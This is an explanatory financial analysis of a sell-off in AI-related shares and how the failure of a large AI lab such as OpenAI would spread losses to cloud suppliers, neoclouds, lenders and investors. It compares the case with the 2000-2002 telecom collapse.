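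Shares in the big cloud companies fell much less than those of the neoclouds. 每日经济新闻 reports falls of more than 3 percent for Microsoft, more than 2 percent for Google and 1.65 percent for Amazon. These companies have large profits from other businesses and can use spare chips themselves, which again suggests that investors were most worried about suppliers with few alternatives. 中财网 also sees the sell-off as a correction of excessive valuations rather than the end of enthusiasm for AI investment. It notes that suppliers such as the server maker Dell still have large backlogs of signed orders, though Oracle's experience in 2025 is a warning that signed orders produce revenue only if the customer can pay.

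### What a single day's prices can't prove

Economists try to isolate the effect of news by subtracting the share's usual response to the market:

**abnormal return = share's return − beta × market's return**

A share's beta is the percentage it usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent. If AMD's beta is 2, the S&P 500's fall of 1.5 percent accounts for 3 percentage points of AMD's loss and leaves 5 for other news. But on December 4 the market fell largely because AI shares did, so this method would subtract part of the effect it is meant to measure. It also can't show how much of the remaining 5 points came from news about OpenAI, Nvidia or export controls.

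A share price is an average over several possible futures, so it can fall for different reasons. Suppose a neocloud's shares will be worth $100 if demand for AI keeps growing and $40 if it stalls. A price of $88 implies an 80 percent chance of growth, ignoring interest. If the price drops 12 percent, to about $77, investors may have lost some faith in demand and now see only a 62 percent chance of growth. Or they may have as much faith in demand as before, but expect the shares to be worth only $87 if it grows, because the company will earn lower rents on its chips.

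Share prices also move sharply without any news about revenue. SoftBank's shares fell more than 10 percent on September 14 after calls to slow down the AI industry, according to Associated Press' *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026). OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the most direct measure of investors' confidence in it is the share price of SoftBank, which owns 13 percent of OpenAI but also has many other holdings.

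Investors' initial reactions can be wrong. They sold Nvidia in January 2025 because they expected demand for chips to weaken, but the stock later almost tripled. They bought Oracle in September 2025 because of its contract with OpenAI, and the stock later lost more than it had gained. Oracle and Broadcom are due to report results in the week after the December sell-off, giving investors their first chance to see whether OpenAI's slowdown has affected orders at its suppliers.

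## What would the failure of a large AI company do?

If a lab as large as OpenAI stopped paying its bills, the companies that borrowed to build its data centres, such as Oracle and the neoclouds, would probably suffer most. The lab's customers could switch to another model. The chips would still work, so surviving labs could rent them for less and might make more money from serving their models.

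### From a lower valuation to bankruptcy

A lab can fail in several ways. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Lower valuation | The lab sells new shares for less than in its previous funding round | Earlier investors and staff who own shares |
| Renegotiated contracts | Suppliers agree to a smaller order, a lower price or later payment | Suppliers |
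| Forced sale | The lab can't raise money and sells itself or its technology | Investors |
| Missed payment | The lab breaks a contract, and suppliers can cut off its chips | Suppliers, then customers |
| Bankruptcy | A court oversees what creditors receive, and the lab can drop contracts | Shareholders, then unsecured creditors |

Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, fell behind on its cloud bills in 2023. In June 2024 new investors put in about $80 million, reportedly at a valuation well below the $1 billion of 2022. Suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future payments, and it survived.

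Inflection AI's deal with Microsoft was close to a forced sale. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff and paid it about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

Builder.ai, which sold software for making apps, went bankrupt in 2025. It had cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million, and a lender then seized $37 million from its accounts. It owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million for cloud services.

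All three were tiny compared with today's leading labs. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion, a thousand times the future payments that Stability AI escaped. OpenAI's lower target valuation of $1.25 trillion would count as a failure in this sense only if investors pay less than in the previous round.

### How the losses would spread

A non-cancellable contract only partly protects a supplier if the AI lab it serves goes bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company keeps operating while a court holds off its creditors, and it can drop contracts it no longer wants. The supplier can claim compensation, but lenders with collateral are paid first, and the supplier may get only a few cents for each dollar it is owed.

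The law also limits what a landlord can claim. If Anthropic dropped a 20-year data-centre lease at the start, and the rent were the same every year, the landlord could claim about three years' rent.

Suppose a lab pays a neocloud $10 billion a year under a contract with four years left. The neocloud spends $1.5 billion a year on power and other running costs and $6 billion on loan payments, which leaves $2.5 billion. The lab goes bankrupt and drops the contract. The chips stand idle for six months, and then a new customer rents them at 60 percent of the old rate.

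In the first year, the neocloud takes in $3 billion and owes $7.5 billion. The table shows the present value of the remaining four years of income at 7 percent interest, excluding anything the neocloud recovers from the lab.

| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rent minus running costs | $28.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Lenders' share | $20.3 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Shareholders' share | $8.5 billion | 0 |

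The shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose 39 percent. If the neocloud had found a new customer immediately at 75 percent of the old rate or more, it could have paid its lenders in full. CoreWeave says it re-rented a batch of H100s at 95 percent of the original price, but that was when chips were scarce. A large lab's failure could create a surplus, because its other suppliers would be looking for new customers at the same time.

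The lenders could seize the chips, but they would have to sell or rent them in the same weak market. Chip makers have usually been paid by then, so they would mainly lose future orders.

Some chip makers have taken on more risk than that. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt behind chips that Anthropic leases, so it might have to pay the lenders if Anthropic couldn't pay the rent. Nvidia agreed in 2025 that until April 2032 it would buy computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

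The lab's shareholders would lose money too. At OpenAI's target valuation, SoftBank's stake of about 13 percent would be worth roughly $160 billion. SoftBank has borrowed to invest, so its lenders might demand repayment and force it to sell other holdings.

### How much do suppliers depend on two labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89 percent of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts counted in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The total includes each contract at its maximum value and excludes data-centre leases, because tenants often resell that capacity as cloud computing.

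A company's backlog, which it reports as remaining performance obligations, is the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil. The table shows how much of three suppliers' backlogs probably depends on OpenAI.

| Supplier | Backlog | OpenAI's part | Share | Source of OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion (August 2026) | About $300 billion | 45% | Press reports |
| Microsoft | $625 billion (December 2025) | About $280 billion | 45% | Microsoft's own disclosure |
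| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion (September 2026) | At most $22.4 billion | 17% | Contract announcements |

CoreWeave has already delivered part of its OpenAI contracts, so the true share is lower. Even with Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion contract, the two labs' combined share would be at most 22 percent.

Anthropic matters more to Google and Amazon. Sean reports that it has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. It can end these contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, although it can also drop parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. AIStockWire found no public information about whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

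SpaceX has much less protection, because from early 2027 either company can end its agreements with Anthropic with 90 days' notice. Those agreements now cover up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to Zinner. SpaceX could at least use some of the returned chips itself, since it trains its own Grok models in the same data centres, according to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026).

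Oracle's filings don't name OpenAI as the customer behind the $300 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* didn't find that figure in either company's statements, although both have announced joint data-centre projects. Accounting rules don't require Oracle to name the customers in its backlog, and no customer provided the 10 percent of past revenue that would have required disclosure. Oracle reported in June 2025 that one contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. $30 billion is about 45 percent of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026.

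Oracle is also more exposed than Microsoft because it has less money to fall back on. In the year to May 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash, but it spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. It warns investors that its data-centre leases typically don't match its customer contracts in length or price, so it could owe rent on a building after the customer has left.

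But part of the $300 billion may carry less risk than it seems. Oracle says most of the growth in its backlog in the first half of 2026 came from contracts in which the customer prepaid for the chips or supplied them. If such a customer fails, Oracle loses the expected income but won't have borrowed to buy the chips. These terms cover newer contracts and may not apply to the original OpenAI deal.

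CoreWeave depends less on OpenAI but could withstand only a smaller loss. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.66 billion, net interest expense of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year, almost three times its expected revenue. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

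CoreWeave increasingly gets money from customers who pay in advance, which reduces its need for loans. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that the company expects $9 billion in prepayments. But these prepayments also expose customers to CoreWeave's failure. If it went bankrupt before delivering the computing, a lab could lose both its advance and the chips it had planned to use.

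Some newer suppliers have made even larger commitments relative to their size. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) calculates that the British neocloud Nscale has an AI commitment worth 3,133 times its yearly revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle.

### When suppliers invest in their customers

Several companies that sell computing to labs also own shares in them. This can make demand look stronger than it is, because some of the money a lab spends with a supplier came from that supplier.

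Suppose a cloud company invests $12 billion in a lab. The lab adds $8 billion from its own customers and spends all $20 billion renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $20 billion in revenue, although only $8 billion came from people who use AI. Its investment doesn't reduce its profit, because it counts the shares as an asset.

The next year, the lab's customers pay 25 percent less and the cloud company stops investing. The lab can spend only $6 billion, so the cloud company's revenue from it falls by 70 percent, and the shares lose value too. An outsider who had treated the $20 billion as independent evidence of demand would have badly misjudged the risk.

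Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement from March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more, Zinner reports. Anthropic can request the additional money until the end of 2030 if it meets revenue targets. Google can defer part of it if Anthropic misses them, so the money might be unavailable when Anthropic needs it most. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares and offers up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

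But these investments are much smaller than the contracts. Even if Google invested the full $30 billion, that would cover only a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic has to pay Google, and most of the rest would have to come from customers. Google and Amazon aren't just getting their own money back, because Anthropic's revenue already exceeds its spending on computing.

OpenAI relies more on investors because it spends more than twice its revenue. In early 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI expanded its contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion. Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion. In 2025 AMD had given OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installs AMD's chips and meets other targets.

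A supplier can have good reasons for such a deal. It knows the customer's plans better than most investors do, and the extra money may help the customer grow faster. If the supplier buys shares instead of lending, the lab also has no debt to repay.

When suppliers invest in AI companies, the suppliers' profits become less reliable as evidence of healthy demand. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A fall in Anthropic's valuation would reverse some of that gain even if Anthropic paid all its bills.

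### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to another. It said higher interest rates and government debt add to the danger because households have less room in their budgets and governments are less able to respond to a crisis.

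The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) puts that at about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers buy many such bonds, so losses could reach people who have never bought an AI company's shares.

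Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reports a much larger figure, just over $4 trillion, for the total potential exposure of six companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The total includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. It isn't an estimate of losses, since the companies get buildings and chips for much of the money and can pay a large part of it from their other businesses.

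A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the large technology companies, mostly as debt. The November 2026 warning therefore escalates an existing concern. The Bank also found that sharp moves in individual markets had so far had little effect on others, and that British banks were resilient.

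The International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated in January 2026 that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in October 2025 that a stock market crash on the scale of the one that began in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion.

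Both estimates concern a fall across the whole market. If OpenAI's shares became worthless, the direct loss at its target valuation would be $1.25 trillion, or less than 4 percent of Gopinath's total. A single lab's failure would cause losses that large only if investors also sold shares in many healthy companies.

Lenders' losses are harder to estimate because many loans are private. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion. A 39 percent loss on those loans, as in the neocloud example, would be about $78 billion. The funds could absorb such a loss more easily over several years than if their investors all tried to withdraw money at once.

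### Would surviving labs make more money?

If a large AI lab failed, many of its chips would sit idle, even if all its paying customers moved to rivals. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that only 26 to 31 percent of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to paying customers, and the rest went to training and free users. If rivals needed the same amount of computing to serve those paying customers, the other 69 to 74 percent of OpenAI's chips would have no immediate use. Rivals might want some for training, but they would probably pay less than OpenAI did.

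The effect on a surviving lab depends on its chip rental contracts. Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour and processes 4 million tokens in that time, so serving costs $1 per million tokens, and two labs each charge $2. If a third lab fails and rent falls to $2.40 an hour, the serving cost falls to 60 cents for a lab that pays the market rate but stays at $1 for a lab with a fixed-price contract.

| Serving price after the failure | Gross margin at market rent | Gross margin with a fixed contract |
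|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 70% | 50% |
| $1.20 | 50% | 17% |
| $0.80 | 25% | −25% |

If token prices hold, the lab that rents at market rates makes 40 percent more gross profit on each token. If token prices fall as fast as rents, that lab's margin stays the same, while the lab with a fixed contract loses most of its margin. Anthropic would be in both positions, because it could replace its SpaceX chips with cheaper ones after giving notice but would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments.

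If a large lab failed, the others would have one fewer competitor and might have less reason to cut prices. They would also gain customers without having to win them from a competitor, although taking on the failed lab's free users would add to their costs.

A bankrupt lab may keep competing, however. If it drops its expensive contracts and most of its debt, it can serve its existing models at a lower cost than its rivals. A buyer could also take over the models for a fraction of what they cost to train. Either could profit at prices too low to cover a solvent lab's training costs, so a failure might prolong the price war that helped cause it.

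Companies that serve open-weight models would probably be the first to benefit from cheap chips, since they have no training costs and many rent chips at current market rates. They compete closely, so customers would soon get most of the savings.

After a large lab failed, the survivors would find it harder to raise money. Investors might assume that other labs' revenue was equally fragile and refuse to fund new models, even if serving had become more profitable. This would hurt OpenAI's remaining rivals less if they could pay for training out of their own income. If every lab trained fewer models, each model would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back its cost.

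### The telecom collapse of 2000 to 2002

The collapse of the American telecommunications industry is the closest precedent for a failure that leaves useful equipment behind. Companies borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a claim from WorldCom, one of the largest network operators, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be more than 12-fold growth a year. Researchers at AT&T found that it was only about doubling each year.

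Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, so the industry needed less cable while it was laying more. By 2002 less than 5 percent of the installed fibre carried traffic, and wholesale prices on some major routes had fallen by more than 90 percent. In AI, rising throughput similarly reduces the number of chips needed per token.

Suppliers had also financed their customers. Lucent, which made network equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. When those customers failed, Lucent lost both the sales and the loans. Some network operators, including Global Crossing and Qwest, sold capacity to each other and counted the deals as revenue, although little of the demand came from outside buyers.

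WorldCom hid its falling profits with false accounts. It paid other phone companies to carry its customers' calls, and these payments were ordinary running costs. From 2001 it recorded billions of dollars of them as investments, which spread the expense over many years. Together with other false entries, this kept the reported payments at about 42 percent of revenue when the true figure was above 50 percent. Rivals cut staff and prices to compete with the false margins WorldCom reported.

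WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting entries in June 2002 and filed for bankruptcy in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Investigators eventually found about $11 billion of false entries in total. The company kept operating and emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, with about $6 billion of debt instead of $41 billion. Competitors complained that bankruptcy had given it an unfair advantage.

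The cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought networks very cheaply. Over the following two decades, video streaming and cloud computing used much of the spare capacity, but the original investors got little of the benefit.

Chips would be much less useful to a later buyer than fibre was. Fibre can last for decades, so two idle years waste perhaps a tenth of its life. If the income from a chip falls by 30 percent a year, as in one of the earlier examples, leaving it idle for its first two years loses 61 percent of its five-year income. The buildings and power connections last longer, but they make up only about a fifth of a data centre's cost.

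Demand for AI chips is also more solid than it was for telecom fibre, most of which had never carried any data. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic about $108 billion a year, and even six-year-old A100s were busy 90 percent of the time in September 2026. A surplus could still develop, because some of that use comes from labs that train models with investors' money and would need fewer chips if the money ran out.

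Nobody has found false accounts like WorldCom's at a leading AI lab, but OpenAI's accounts aren't public, so outsiders have few ways to check. Suppliers' filings don't provide the missing information either. When a report about OpenAI's revenue pushed down the shares of seven suppliers on October 8, 2026, Cape Fear Advisors searched the suppliers' filings for that day and the next and found no mention of OpenAI.

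### Could the industry absorb the loss?

The first argument for limited damage is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to run out of money suddenly. Mowshowitz calculates that even before its stock market listing, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI had a similar amount of cash at the end of September.

The largest suppliers are also very profitable. Global Data Center Hub notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres with cash from their operations. If a lab stopped paying Microsoft, Microsoft could use the chips for its own products or rent them to other customers, and its software income would help cover the loss. Many network owners in the telecom collapse had little other income.

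Oracle is financially weaker than these companies but stronger than a neocloud. Its older business of maintaining customers' software brings in almost $20 billion a year, more than four times its interest bill for the year to May 2026. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion in operating cash flow for the following quarter and raised $20 billion by selling shares, but it still spent $5 billion more than its operations generated.

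Oracle's managers also say they can move computing capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. That would help if a single customer left during a shortage, but not much if nobody else needed the chips. The same article cites a Goldman Sachs warning that data-centre occupancy would peak in late 2026.

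OpenAI's cash is also only about 17 percent of its roughly $750 billion in compute commitments. That cash could pay its bills for a while, but it couldn't replace revenue for the rest of the decade. OpenAI therefore seems more likely to fail gradually than suddenly, asking suppliers to reduce orders or delay deliveries while it still had money.

That would give suppliers time to stop building. Oracle could delay chip orders, and its lenders would lose less than if it had filled every data centre with chips before OpenAI ran into trouble. More of the damage would fall on Nvidia and other chip makers, which would lose expected sales but have much less debt to repay than Oracle.
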